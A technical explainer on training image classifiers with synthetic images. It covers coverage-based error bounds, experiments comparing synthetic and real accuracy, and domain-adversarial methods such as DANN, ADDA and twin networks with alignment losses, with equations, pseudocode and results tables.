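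Low error on synthetic images guarantees nothing about the kinds of photograph that the generator misses. Suppose the synthetic images cover 70% of the kinds of photograph that the network will be used on. A sufficiently flexible network has a setting of its weights that gives the best answer on everything the generator can produce and the opposite answer on the other 30%. This setting has almost the lowest possible error on synthetic images. Even infinitely many synthetic test images could not distinguish it from a good classifier, because the two differ only on images that the generator never makes.

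If coverage is zero, the same argument applies to all photographs, and error on them can approach 100%. Coverage is zero as long as no generated image exactly matches a photograph, even if the generated images come arbitrarily close. Some older generators compute every image from a fairly short list of random numbers, so their output forms a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and photographs almost never lie exactly on it. Odunlami and colleagues consider it an open question whether diffusion models also have zero coverage.

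### Why closeness alone does not help

Making the synthetic images extremely similar to photographs may not solve the problem. A common measure of similarity is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one has to move the images of one collection to turn it into the other. This distance can be tiny even when the two collections share no images.

The 2,000 alternating points also illustrate this if the labels are changed. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and every point has the label 1, so that source and target labels agree completely. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is about 0.0005, because moving each source point to its neighbour turns one set into the other. If the classifiers are no longer limited to cut-offs and can output any label at any point, one of them outputs 1 on all source points and 0 on all target points. It has no error on the source and is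 always wrong on the target. Packing the points more densely can bring the Wasserstein distance arbitrarily close to zero, but such a classifier is still always wrong on the target.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues also accounts for this example. The joint error is now zero, because predicting 1 everywhere is correct on both sets. The divergence is 2, its maximum, because flexible classifiers can agree on every source point and disagree on every target point. So the same 2,000 points can have a divergence near zero or at its maximum, depending on which classifiers are allowed.

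The bad classifier must change its answer abruptly between nearby points. Odunlami and colleagues rule this out with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change as its input changes. They apply one limit to the network's score, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. A second limit applies to the true score that an ideal classifier would use.

Suppose the network classifies a synthetic image correctly with a score of 3, and the score can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The score then cannot reach zero within a distance of 1.5. If the true score at that image is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit, it cannot reach zero within 0.5. For any photograph less than 0.5 away, neither score has changed sign, so the network's answer is still the best one. Now suppose every synthetic image that the network gets right is surrounded by a ball whose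 radius is the smaller of these two distances for that image. The excess error on photographs is at most the share of photographs that lie outside all the balls, even if no photograph coincides with a synthetic image.

Under similar limits they also prove a guarantee that improves as the Wasserstein distance shrinks. But a network under a strict limit may be unable to fit the task, because its output can only change slowly. The condition is also hard to use with images, because nobody knows how fast the true score changes from one photograph to the next. The balls around an ordinary network's training images would also be very small, since researchers have known since 2013 that changes invisible to people can flip such a network's answer.

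### Cats, bears and a classifier built to fail

To find out which case applies to current generators, Odunlami and colleagues used 1,300 photographs from each of eight ImageNet classes, four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned every photograph, and four generators used the captions as prompts: FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. The first three each made an image for all 10,400 photographs. HunyuanImage, which was expensive to run, made only 1,000, for a total of 32,200 synthetic images. The captions were meant to keep the content the same, so that the synthetic images would differ from the photographs mainly in appearance.

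A domain classifier trained on top of V-JEPA, a large pretrained network that was not trained on ImageNet, separated generated images from photographs almost perfectly. Separating them without error over every possible image would prove that coverage is zero, but near-perfect separation on a finite sample only suggests that coverage is small. Some of the difference may come from the JPEG compression of ImageNet's photographs, but the theorems apply whatever the cause. Near-perfect separation corresponds roughly to $e = 0.01$ in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, which makes the bound too high to be useful.

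Next they deliberately built the bad classifier by training a network on generated images with correct labels and photographs with swapped labels. Its error was up to 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on photographs. If the generators covered the photographs well, the correct and swapped labels would contradict each other as the number of images grew, and no network could fit both. In an earlier experiment with points in a plane, the same method had produced a classifier whose error was within 0.2 percentage points of the best possible on synthetic data and of the worst possible on real data.

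They also trained 90 networks in the ordinary way, on generated images alone, and measured each one's error on new generated images and on photographs. The networks came from 14 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, with their depth, width and other settings drawn at random. None of them resembled the built classifier. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images tended to have lower error on photographs. The relationship was strongest for Qwen-Image, with an $r^2$ of 0.92, which means that a straight line through the 90 results accounts for 92% of the variation in error.

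### Why ordinary training does not find the worst case

The bad classifier had to be trained on photographs with swapped labels. To fail this way, a network must detect an image's origin and reverse its answer for photographs. Ordinary training on synthetic images encourages neither, since every training image has the same origin and reversing the answer on photographs doesn't lower the loss. The network's answers on photographs are then a side effect of what it learned from synthetic images. If it learned to recognize bears by their round ears and thick muzzles, those features will often identify bears in photographs too.

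That is an unproven intuition. The synthetic data alone cannot explain the outcome, because the good and the bad classifier fit them equally well. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the difference to the inductive biases of neural networks, meaning that their design, starting weights and training procedure favour some solutions over others. They do not explain why these biases help so much, but link the question to the older puzzle of why neural networks do so much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts.

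Avoiding the worst case is also a low standard. Odunlami and colleagues show this by moving a disk of synthetic points away from the real ones. When they moved it along the boundary between the two classes, the typical network still did much better than guessing after the disk no longer overlapped the real points. When they moved it across the boundary, one class vanished from the training data and the error jumped to the level of guessing. At one intermediate distance, some runs did as well as possible and others no better than guessing, though only the random seed differed. The network that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained on images from Qwen-Image also avoided the worst case, but it still got nine in ten photographs wrong.

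### Choosing between networks without photographs

If accuracy on synthetic images correlates strongly with accuracy on photographs, one could test several networks on synthetic images and use the best one. Similar correlations exist between different sets of photographs. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plotting accuracy on the original test set against accuracy on a newly collected version gave points almost exactly on a line ($R^2$ = 0.997, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale). Theoretical bounds would have allowed a wide scatter.

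This regularity can fail. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue images from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse elsewhere. Generated images seem a likely case, because some of them do not match their labels.

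*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared how object detectors for drone images rank on synthetic images and on photographs. In one test, a generator added debris to real drone photographs of roads. Four detectors scored lower on these images than on real photographs of debris but ranked in the same order, and the same detector came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the test images. In the other test, the synthetic images came from a different generator and showed other scenes, and the detectors had to find pedestrians and vehicles. The detector that did best on photographs came last on these synthetic images.

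| Detector | AP on photographs | AP on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

The four detectors are about two points apart on photographs, and Zhi and colleagues did not test whether their ranking would hold under resampling. The ranking that the synthetic test reversed may therefore have been partly due to chance. Even so, detectors that are nearly equal on photographs differed by up to 13 points on the synthetic test.

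In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic and 7 real test sets. They measured how well each synthetic set reproduced the differences between models on the real sets, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete reversal. The average correlation ranged from 0.90 for MorphFace and Vec2Face to −0.46 for ControlFace10k, which its makers designed for testing.

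Closeness to real images did not show which synthetic sets were the best tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured closeness with the Fréchet distance, a squared Wasserstein distance between simplified descriptions of the images' features. Sets very far from real faces were all poor tests. Among the closer ones, CemiFace was nearer to the real sets than Vec2Face but ranked the models less reliably (0.65 against 0.87, on a measure that uses only the models' order). The researchers could find out which synthetic sets to trust only by comparing them with real ones.

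Testing a network on 1,000 labelled photographs, drawn at random from the target domain and kept out of training, bounds its error on real images directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability, whatever data the network was trained on. If the same photographs are used to choose among 90 networks, the margin for all of them at once grows to only 6.4 points.

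## Domain-adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers only the first term of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, the error on synthetic images. Domain-adversarial training also tries to reduce the divergence between synthetic images and photographs. Because a network's classifier works on features rather than pixels, the network can learn its task while also learning features that a domain classifier cannot use to tell synthetic images from photographs. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the version that most later work builds on, and Ganin and colleagues extended it in a longer paper. It is usually called DANN, for domain-adversarial neural network.

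### Three networks and one objective

A DANN adds a domain classifier $D$ to the usual feature extractor $F$ and label classifier $C$. The domain classifier receives the same feature vector as $C$ and outputs the probability that the image comes from the target domain, here photographs. Each batch contains 64 labelled synthetic images and 64 unlabelled photographs.

The synthetic half gives the label loss $L_{\text{label}}$, the ordinary cross-entropy. Both halves give the domain loss,

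$$L_{\text{dom}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{synthetic}} \log\big(1 - D(F(x_s))\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{real}} \log D(F(x_t)),$$

where $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of synthetic and real images. This loss needs no annotators, because everyone knows which folder an image came from. If $D$ can only guess and outputs 0.5 for every image, each average is 0.69 and the loss is about 1.39.

The objective combines the two losses:

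$$E = L_{\text{label}} - \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}.$$

Training adjusts $F$ and $C$ to make $E$ small, and $D$ to make $E$ large. Because the domain loss has a minus sign in $E$, $D$ gets better at telling synthetic images from real ones while $F$ changes to make that harder. An engineer chooses $\lambda$, which is unrelated to the joint error $\lambda$ in the bound. At $\lambda = 0$ the method reduces to synthetic-only training.

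The three parts have weights $\theta_F$, $\theta_C$ and $\theta_D$. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes them as follows:

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_F}\right)$$

$$\theta_C \leftarrow \theta_C - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_C}, \qquad \theta_D \leftarrow \theta_D - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_D}.$$

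Suppose that for one weight in the feature extractor the label gradient is 0.30 and the domain gradient is 0.20, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5. The combined gradient is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.002, compared with 0.003 for the label loss alone. The step is a third smaller because lowering this weight improves classification but also makes an image's origin easier to detect. If the domain gradient were 0.80 instead, the combined gradient would be −0.10 and the weight would go up, making classification worse. Adding the domain term instead of subtracting it would give 0.40 in the original example, and the feature extractor would learn to make the features of real and synthetic images more different.

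Training should end at a saddle point, where no small change to $F$ and $C$ lowers $E$ and no small change to $D$ raises it. The engineer then throws $D$ away and uses $C(F(x))$ on new photographs.

### The gradient reversal layer

Deep learning software normally minimises one loss for all weights, whereas here $F$ and $D$ need the domain gradient with opposite signs. Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between $F$ and $D$. When the features pass forward through it, they come out unchanged. When the gradient comes back, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$:

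$$R(f) = f, \qquad \frac{dR}{df} = -\lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. No real function satisfies both equations, since the slope of $R(f) = f$ is 1, but software allows a programmer to define the two passes separately. The layer has no weights to train. Everything after it, meaning $D$, gets the ordinary gradient, and everything before it gets the reversed one.

One training step then looks like this:

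```
# p runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end
lam = 2 / (1 + exp(-10 * p)) - 1

x_s, y_s = next 64 synthetic images and their labels
x_t      = next 64 photographs, without labels

f_s = F(x_s)
f_t = F(x_t)

label_loss  = mean(cross_entropy(C(f_s), y_s))
domain_loss = mean(cross_entropy(D(reverse(f_s, lam)), synthetic))
            + mean(cross_entropy(D(reverse(f_t, lam)), real))

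total = label_loss + domain_loss
compute all gradients of total, going backwards
update the weights of F, C and D
```

The last loss has a plus sign, as in Ganin and Lempitsky, because `reverse` already supplies the minus. The matching formula in the longer paper has a minus sign, which would cancel the reversal for $F$ and train $D$ to be wrong, so implementations should follow the three updates above instead.

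The first line of the code is the schedule for $\lambda$ that both papers use:

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1.$$

The weight on the reversed gradient starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.85 after a quarter, and stays close to 1 in the second half. At the start $D$ has learned nothing, so its gradient is mostly noise, and the schedule keeps that noise out of the features. Ganin and colleagues did not tune the formula. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses it unchanged in a network that reconstructs brain scans and has to generalize from adults to newborns.

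The schedule applies only to the feature extractor. Ganin and colleagues also multiply the update of $D$ by $\lambda$ in their equations, but in their experiments they kept that factor at 1 so that $D$ learned as fast as the label classifier. The code above also keeps it at 1.

### Synthetic digits and traffic signs

Two of the original experiments went from synthetic images to photographs. The first used about 500,000 images of numbers made from Windows fonts, with the text, position, rotation, colours and blur varied by hand to resemble SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs. The main remaining difference was the background clutter in the real pictures. The second used 100,000 synthetic traffic signs in 43 classes, with GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German signs, as the target. In the longer paper, 31,367 of those photographs were the unlabelled training images and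 the rest were the test set.

The two papers report slightly different scores for the same experiments. Scores are percent accuracy on photographs, and the last column shows how much of the gap adaptation closed.

| Task and paper | Synthetic only | Adapted | Trained on labelled photographs | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, Ganin and Lempitsky | 86.65 | 90.48 | 92.44 | 66% |
| House numbers, Ganin and colleagues | 86.74 | 91.09 | 92.20 | 80% |
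| Traffic signs, Ganin and Lempitsky | 74.00 | 88.66 | 99.87 | 57% |
| Traffic signs, Ganin and colleagues | 79.00 | 88.65 | 99.80 | 46% |

These results were strong for their time, since the networks had only two or three convolutional layers and were not pretrained on ImageNet. The share of the gap closed, shown in the last column, depends on the baseline. For traffic signs, the adapted score hardly changed between the two papers, but the synthetic-only score rose by 5 points, so the share fell from 57% to 46%. Even after adaptation, the networks misclassified about one sign in nine, compared with one in 500 or fewer when trained on labelled photographs.

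Ganin and colleagues also trained the network on 430 labelled photographs of signs, ten per class, along with the synthetic images and the unlabelled photographs. This mixture had the lowest error of any they tried, though they left a thorough test for later work.

The method failed when the network was trained on MNIST, a set of black-and-white handwritten digits, and tested on the much more varied house numbers in SVHN. The network got about 25% of the house numbers right, and adaptation did not raise this. From SVHN to MNIST, adaptation raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%. Ganin and colleagues plotted the features before adaptation and found that the MNIST-trained network separated the two domains strongly, while the SVHN-trained network mixed them much more. If this difference explains the results, adversarial training works best when the source images are varied enough for the network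 to handle some of the target images before adaptation. It would then be a poor substitute for variety in a synthetic training set.

Domain-adversarial training also helped pretrained networks. On Office, a set of product pictures and photographs of office objects, it raised the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained network from 64.2% to 73.0% when the source was pictures from Amazon and the target was webcam images. When the source was photographs from a better camera, which were already close to the webcam images, accuracy rose only from 96.1% to 96.4%. The approach also worked for matching photographs of the same person from different cameras, a task without classes.

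### What the adversarial loss does to the features

Ganin and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small example in the longer paper. They drew 300 points in a plane, forming two interlocking crescents, one for each class. For the target, they drew another such set and rotated it 35 degrees. They then trained an ordinary network and a DANN, each with 15 hidden units. Both had a domain classifier attached, but its gradient was blocked from reaching the ordinary network's features.

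The ordinary network classified the source points correctly but got some rotated points wrong. The DANN classified every point in both sets correctly. In the ordinary network, several hidden units responded to the angle of rotation, and the domain classifier detected this. The DANN had no such units, and its domain classifier failed to separate the two sets.

This is close to an ideal case, because rotating the crescents moved the points without changing how the classes looked relative to one another. A correct alignment therefore existed, and a 35-degree rotation was too small for the wrong one to look better. With photographs, there may be no guarantee that a correct alignment exists or that it will look better than a wrong one.

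### A domain classifier that is too strong or too weak

The method depends on a rough balance between the feature extractor $F$ and the domain classifier $D$. Early in training, synthetic and real images are usually easy to tell apart, and when $D$ is nearly always right, it gives $F$ almost no gradient.

For a real photograph, let $q = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ be the probability that the domain classifier $D$ gives to the wrong answer, "synthetic", where $s$ is $D$'s score. The domain loss is $-\log(1-q)$, and its slope with respect to $s$ is $q$. Gradient reversal flips the sign of this slope and scales it by $\lambda$, so the feature extractor $F$ is trained towards features that look more synthetic, by a gradient whose size at $s$ is $\lambda q$. If $D$ is 99% sure that the photograph is real, $q$ is 0.01 and the gradient is tiny, just when the features most need to change.

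A common remedy is to train $F$ on a different loss. With swapped labels, $F$ minimises $-\log q$, which has a slope of $-(1-q)$. This is the usual loss in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The survey *Deep Visual Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes a "domain confusion" loss, which falls as the output of $D$ approaches 50/50 and has a slope of $q - 0.5$. The table gives the resulting push towards "synthetic", leaving out $\lambda$.

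| Probability $q$ that $D$ gives to "synthetic" | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | Domain confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ($D$ nearly sure, and right) | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 ($D$ guessing) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 ($D$ wrong) | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

Swapped labels help most in the first row. Gradient reversal has a second weakness in the last row, where the push is strongest even though $D$ already classifies the photograph as synthetic, so the features can overshoot. However, Ganin and Lempitsky tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement. Their domains may not have been different enough for the gradient to vanish, or the schedule for $\lambda$ may have mattered more.

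According to the same survey, Shen and colleagues borrowed another remedy from the Wasserstein GAN. They replace the domain classifier with a network that outputs an unlimited score instead of a probability. They also limit how fast this score can change, so that the gap between the two domains' average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance. The gradient from this distance does not fade when the domains are completely separate.

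A weak domain classifier is harder to notice because its error is nearly 50%, which is also the result the engineer hopes for. In theory, $D$ should be able to represent every disagreement between two label classifiers, since the divergence in the bound measures these disagreements. Ganin and Lempitsky mention a design that would do this, in which two copies of the label classifier feed a small network that detects when they differ. In practice, they used three ordinary layers with 1,024 units in each hidden layer (fewer for MNIST), and the longer paper describes this choice as arbitrary.

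The simplest check is to freeze the trained features, train a new domain classifier on them, and compute the proxy A-distance from its error on held-out images. Ganin and colleagues did this with linear classifiers on Amazon reviews, and DANN features had the smallest distance. However, a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would detect, and the distance does not always predict accuracy. In the same experiments, features from mSDA, which learns by reconstructing corrupted inputs, had a larger distance between domains than the raw data, yet classifiers that used them were more accurate in most of the tests.

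### Why training can be unstable

Ordinary training minimizes a single loss. In domain-adversarial training, each update to $F$ changes the problem $D$ is trained on, and vice versa, so the two can oscillate without converging.

A model with two numbers shows the mechanism. Let $x$ be the difference between the average value of one feature on photographs and on synthetic images, and let $y$ be the weight that $D$ gives to this feature. Close to the point where $x$ and $y$ are both zero, the domain loss falls in proportion to $xy$. A step that updates both at once therefore gives

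$$x \leftarrow x - \eta y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + \eta x,$$

with the constants absorbed into $\eta$. Suppose photographs have larger values ($x > 0$) at the start. Then $y$ grows, which pushes $x$ down, through zero and on to negative values. Now the photographs have smaller values than the synthetic images, $y$ turns around, and the cycle starts again. Each step also multiplies the distance from the balance point by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta = 0.1$ that is only half a percent per step, but after 1,000 steps the distance has grown about 145 times.

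Real networks have curved losses and many features, so they seldom diverge like this, but the model still explains why two standard precautions help. A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral sharply, since the spiral's radius grows by a fraction of about $\eta^2/2$ per step. Ganin and colleagues lowered theirs from 0.01 to about 0.0017 during training. A penalty on large weights in $D$ changes the second update to $y \leftarrow y + \eta x - \eta c y$, and if $c$ is larger than $\eta$, the spiral turns inward.

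Even in a stable run, accuracy on the target images can fall if training goes on too long. Ganin and colleagues saw this in their Office experiments, where target accuracy fell slightly late in training while source accuracy was still improving. The drop was much larger without the domain classifier, so they concluded that the adversarial loss also works as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely.

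### Choosing the settings without labelled photographs

Without labelled photographs, an engineer cannot choose $\lambda$ by testing which value works best on real images. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest choosing a value that gives low error on held-out source images and high domain-classifier error, and report that adaptation generally succeeded when both conditions held. This rule ignores the joint error, so a network can meet both conditions and still perform poorly on real images.

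The longer paper uses a more direct test, called reverse validation, in its experiments with small networks:

1. Set aside a tenth of the labelled source data and a tenth of the unlabelled target data.
2. Train a DANN on the rest with one choice of settings.
3. Use this network to label the target data.
4. Train a second DANN in the opposite direction, with the target data and their new labels as its source and the original source data, without labels, as its target.
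5. Measure the error of the second network on the source data from step 1, whose true labels are known.

Reverse validation selects the settings that give the second network the lowest error on the source data. If the first network labels the photographs badly, the second learns from bad labels and usually does badly on the source data too. But the test can miss a consistent mistake. If the first network confuses buses with trains on every photograph, the second may learn to undo that swap and still have a low error. Reverse validation also requires training two networks for every setting. Ganin and colleagues thought a search would take too much computation for their larger image networks, so they used fixed schedules.

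### ADDA and separate encoders

A DANN uses one feature extractor for both kinds of image. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng et al., 2017) introduced ADDA, which has a separate encoder for each domain. The target encoder can then process photographs differently from the first layer, for example by compensating for sensor noise that renderings lack.

ADDA works in separate stages, which *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) sets out as pretraining, adversarial adaptation and testing:

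1. Train a source encoder $M_s$ and a classifier $C$ on the labelled synthetic images, then freeze both.
2. Copy the weights of $M_s$ into a new target encoder $M_t$. Train a domain classifier $D$ to tell the features $M_s(x_s)$ of synthetic images from the features $M_t(x_t)$ of photographs, and train $M_t$ against it.
3. Classify new photographs with $C(M_t(x))$.

In the second stage $D$ outputs the probability that a feature vector comes from a synthetic image, and the two networks minimise separate losses:

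$$L_D = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(M_s(x_s))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(M_t(x_t))\big)\big], \qquad L_{M_t} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(M_t(x_t))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images. The loss for $M_t$ is the one with swapped labels from the table above, so it gives a strong gradient even when $D$ is nearly always right.

Freezing the source encoder removes one cause of instability, since only the photographs' features move and the synthetic ones stay where $C$ learned to classify them. However, no label loss constrains the target encoder. $M_t$ could send every photograph of a 3 to the region where synthetic 8s lie and every 8 to the region of the 3s. If the two digits are equally common, the overall distributions would still match perfectly and $D$ could not detect the swap. Tzeng and colleagues warn that a target model without shared weights may quickly reach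 such a degenerate solution. To guard against this, they start $M_t$ from the source encoder's weights, so that most photographs begin near the right class and have only a short way to move. This safeguard is weak if the network trained on synthetic images gets most photographs wrong.

Other designs fall between these two. Domain Separation Networks, for example, combine a shared encoder with a private one for each domain.

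### Moving the domain classifier to the output

Segmentation makes adversarial training harder, because each region's feature vector contains thousands of numbers that describe colour and texture as well as class. Tsai and colleagues therefore designed AdaptSegNet, which applies the domain classifier to the network's predictions instead of its features.

For each pixel the network outputs 19 probabilities, one for each class. Together these form a map of the scene, with road at the bottom, sky at the top and cars standing on the road. A game and a real city look different as pictures but have similar maps. When a network trained on GTA5 makes errors on photographs, its maps become ragged and implausible, and the domain classifier can detect this. A small convolutional domain classifier $D$ examines the map $P$ and outputs, for each region, the probability that it belongs to a synthetic image.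 The segmentation network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{seg}}(P_s) - \lambda_{\text{adv}} \sum_{\text{regions}} \log D(P_t),$$

where $P_s$ is the map for a synthetic image and $P_t$ the map for a photograph. This is again the loss with swapped labels.

In their comparison, aligning the outputs gave better results than aligning the features and was less sensitive to the weight $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$. Across four values of this weight, the output version scored between 40.1 and 41.4 mIoU on Cityscapes after training on GTA5. Low sensitivity matters because an engineer without labelled photographs has no good way to find the best weight. The full version attaches a second domain classifier to a prediction made from an earlier layer, so that the adversarial gradient reaches the lower layers more directly.

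*Towards Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Progressive Feature Refinement* (2020) lists a score of 42.4 for the full version. The same network scored 36.6 without adaptation and 65.1 with real labels, so adaptation closed about a fifth of the gap. Scores still varied widely by class, from 86.5 for road and 73.7 for car to 14.8 for traffic signs and 3.9 for trains.

The loss only encourages the network to make similar-looking predictions on game and real images, so its features may still reveal whether an image came from the game and are not domain-invariant in the strict sense. This may be an advantage, because a feature extractor under less pressure to discard information is less likely to discard something useful.

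Tsai and colleagues' domain classifier compares whole maps without checking that each class in the synthetic images matches the same class in the real ones. Fan and colleagues argue that adversarial methods in general share this flaw, because matching the overall distributions can let classes overlap. Class-conditional discriminators are meant to fix this. *Bridging Synthetic and Real-World Domains* (2025) combines them with a gradient reversal layer to find industrial smoke in photographs after training on synthetic scenes.

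### Recent uses of the reversal layer

Adversarial losses now mostly appear as one part of a larger system. *FMA-Net* (2026) uses one in a system that detects attempts to deceive face recognition, for instance with a mask or a printed photograph. Such detectors work better with several kinds of sensor image, and when one kind is missing, the system generates it from the others. The generated images differ from real recordings, so a domain classifier learns to tell the two apart, and a gradient reversal layer trains the image encoder to remove the difference from its features. The encoder has to remove signs that an image was generated while keeping the signs that a face is fake, which the label classifier needs, and too strong a reversal could remove both.

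Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, measured how much the adversarial part contributes. Their task was domain generalization, so the network never got images from the target domains. They began with 19,395 photographs of streets on clear days and had a diffusion model generate 11,233 further street scenes, including fog, rain and night. Here the labelled source is real and the generated images stand in for the unknown targets. The test images showed four conditions: clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night, and daytime fog. (The rainy test images are themselves photographs to which someone had added artificial rain.)

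The adversarial part, which they call soft fusion, changes the usual recipe in one respect. A normal domain classifier gets images that are either source or not. Li and colleagues also mix the features of a photograph and a generated image in random proportions,

$$f_{\text{mix}} = m f_s + (1-m) f_g,$$

where $f_s$ and $f_g$ are the two feature vectors and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that tends to lie near the middle. They mix the domain labels in the same proportions. If $m$ is 0.7 and the generated image shows fog, the correct answer for the domain classifier is 70% "clear day" and 30% "fog". The aim is to smooth the boundary between domains, so that the gradient changes gradually instead of jumping from one domain to the next.

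The second part of the system, inside the feature extractor, removes each image's own mean and variance from its features, which strips out much of the style. It then adds back the channels that make the network's predictions more certain. The table gives the average precision of the same Faster R-CNN object detector with different parts of the system switched on.

| Training | Clear night | Dusk, rain | Night, rain | Fog | Average |
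|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clear days only | 31.2 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Generated images simply mixed in | 31.8 | 26.5 | 12.5 | 32.7 | 25.9 |
| Adversarial part only | 35.8 | 31.4 | 13.2 | 36.2 | 29.2 |
| Channel selection part only | 40.5 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
| Both parts | 40.5 | 34.5 | 16.2 | 37.5 | 32.2 |
| Both parts and MIC | 40.2 | 39.8 | 20.2 | 38.6 | 34.7 |

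Simply mixing in the generated images gained only 0.6 points, and adversarial training added another 3.3. When channel selection was already in place, though, adversarial training added only 1.3 points, so the two seem to fix much of the same problem. The headline score of 34.7 also depends on MIC, a separate domain adaptation method that reaches 31.0 by itself.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with removing information about an image's origin from the features. The adversarial component raised the score from 50.2 to 54.1 on new photographs of clear days, the condition in the training set. Making the features insensitive to weather or to the generator would not obviously help there on its own. This fits the observation by Ganin and colleagues that the adversarial loss also regularises the network.

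Li and colleagues ran a similar test on segmentation. They used GTA5 as the source and, in place of real target images, 6,000 images that they generated from GTA5's label maps with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The domain classifier was therefore trained to distinguish game images from generated ones, without any real photographs. On three sets of real street photographs, DeepLab-v2 averaged 38.9 mIoU without their additions, 45.2 with the adversarial part, and 48.1 with the full system.

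This looks like a larger success than in detection, but the generated images themselves may account for much of the rise, and the comparison does not include a model trained by simply mixing them in. DGInStyle, the earlier method whose image generator Li and colleagues borrowed, averaged 46.6 on the same three sets without their adversarial loss, more than the adversarial part achieved alone. The training recipes differ, so the two figures are not enough to determine how much the adversarial loss contributed.

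## Twin networks that map synthetic and real images to the same features

Domain-adversarial training measures the difference between synthetic and real features with a domain classifier, and much of its instability comes from training that classifier against the feature extractor. A twin network, also called a Siamese network, replaces the domain classifier with a fixed formula. One copy of the feature extractor, or stream, receives synthetic images and the other receives photographs. An alignment loss grows with the distance between their features, and training lowers one sum,

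$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{align}},$$

where $\lambda$ is again a weight that the engineer chooses. All the network's weights now move to lower the same number, so the spiral described in the previous section cannot arise. If the two streams share all their weights, they are in effect one network run twice.

The alignment loss is not enough by itself. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, point out that a network could reduce it to zero by mapping every image to a single point, which would make classification impossible. The label loss prevents this because the classifier needs different features for different classes.

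Twin designs differ mainly in what they compare. The strictest version compares matched pairs, each made of a synthetic image $x^s_i$ and a photograph $x^r_i$ with the same content:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| F(x^s_i) - F(x^r_i) \big\|^2 .$$

Closely matched pairs of synthetic and real images are hard to get. A looser version of the method compares images of the same class, such as any synthetic bus with any real bus, which requires class labels for at least some photographs. The loosest version compares the whole collection of synthetic features with the whole collection of real ones. Like adversarial training, it needs only unlabelled photographs.

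### Same-class pairs and the contrastive loss

Motiian, Piccirilli and colleagues (2017), in *Unified Deep Supervised Domain Adaptation and Generalization*, worked on the case in which someone has labelled a handful of target images. Let $D$ be the distance between the features of a source image and a target image. The cost of the pair depends on whether the two labels agree:

$$\text{same class: } \tfrac{1}{2} D^2, \qquad \text{different classes: } \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; m - D)^2 .$$

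The margin $m$ sets how far apart different classes should be. With a margin of 1 and a distance of 0.6, a same-class pair has a loss of ½ × 0.36 = 0.18 and a different-class pair has a loss of ½ × 0.16 = 0.08. The slopes of these losses with respect to distance are 0.6 and −0.4, so training moves the first pair together and the second apart. Once a bus and a train are more than 1 apart, their loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The total loss also includes the ordinary label loss on the source images.

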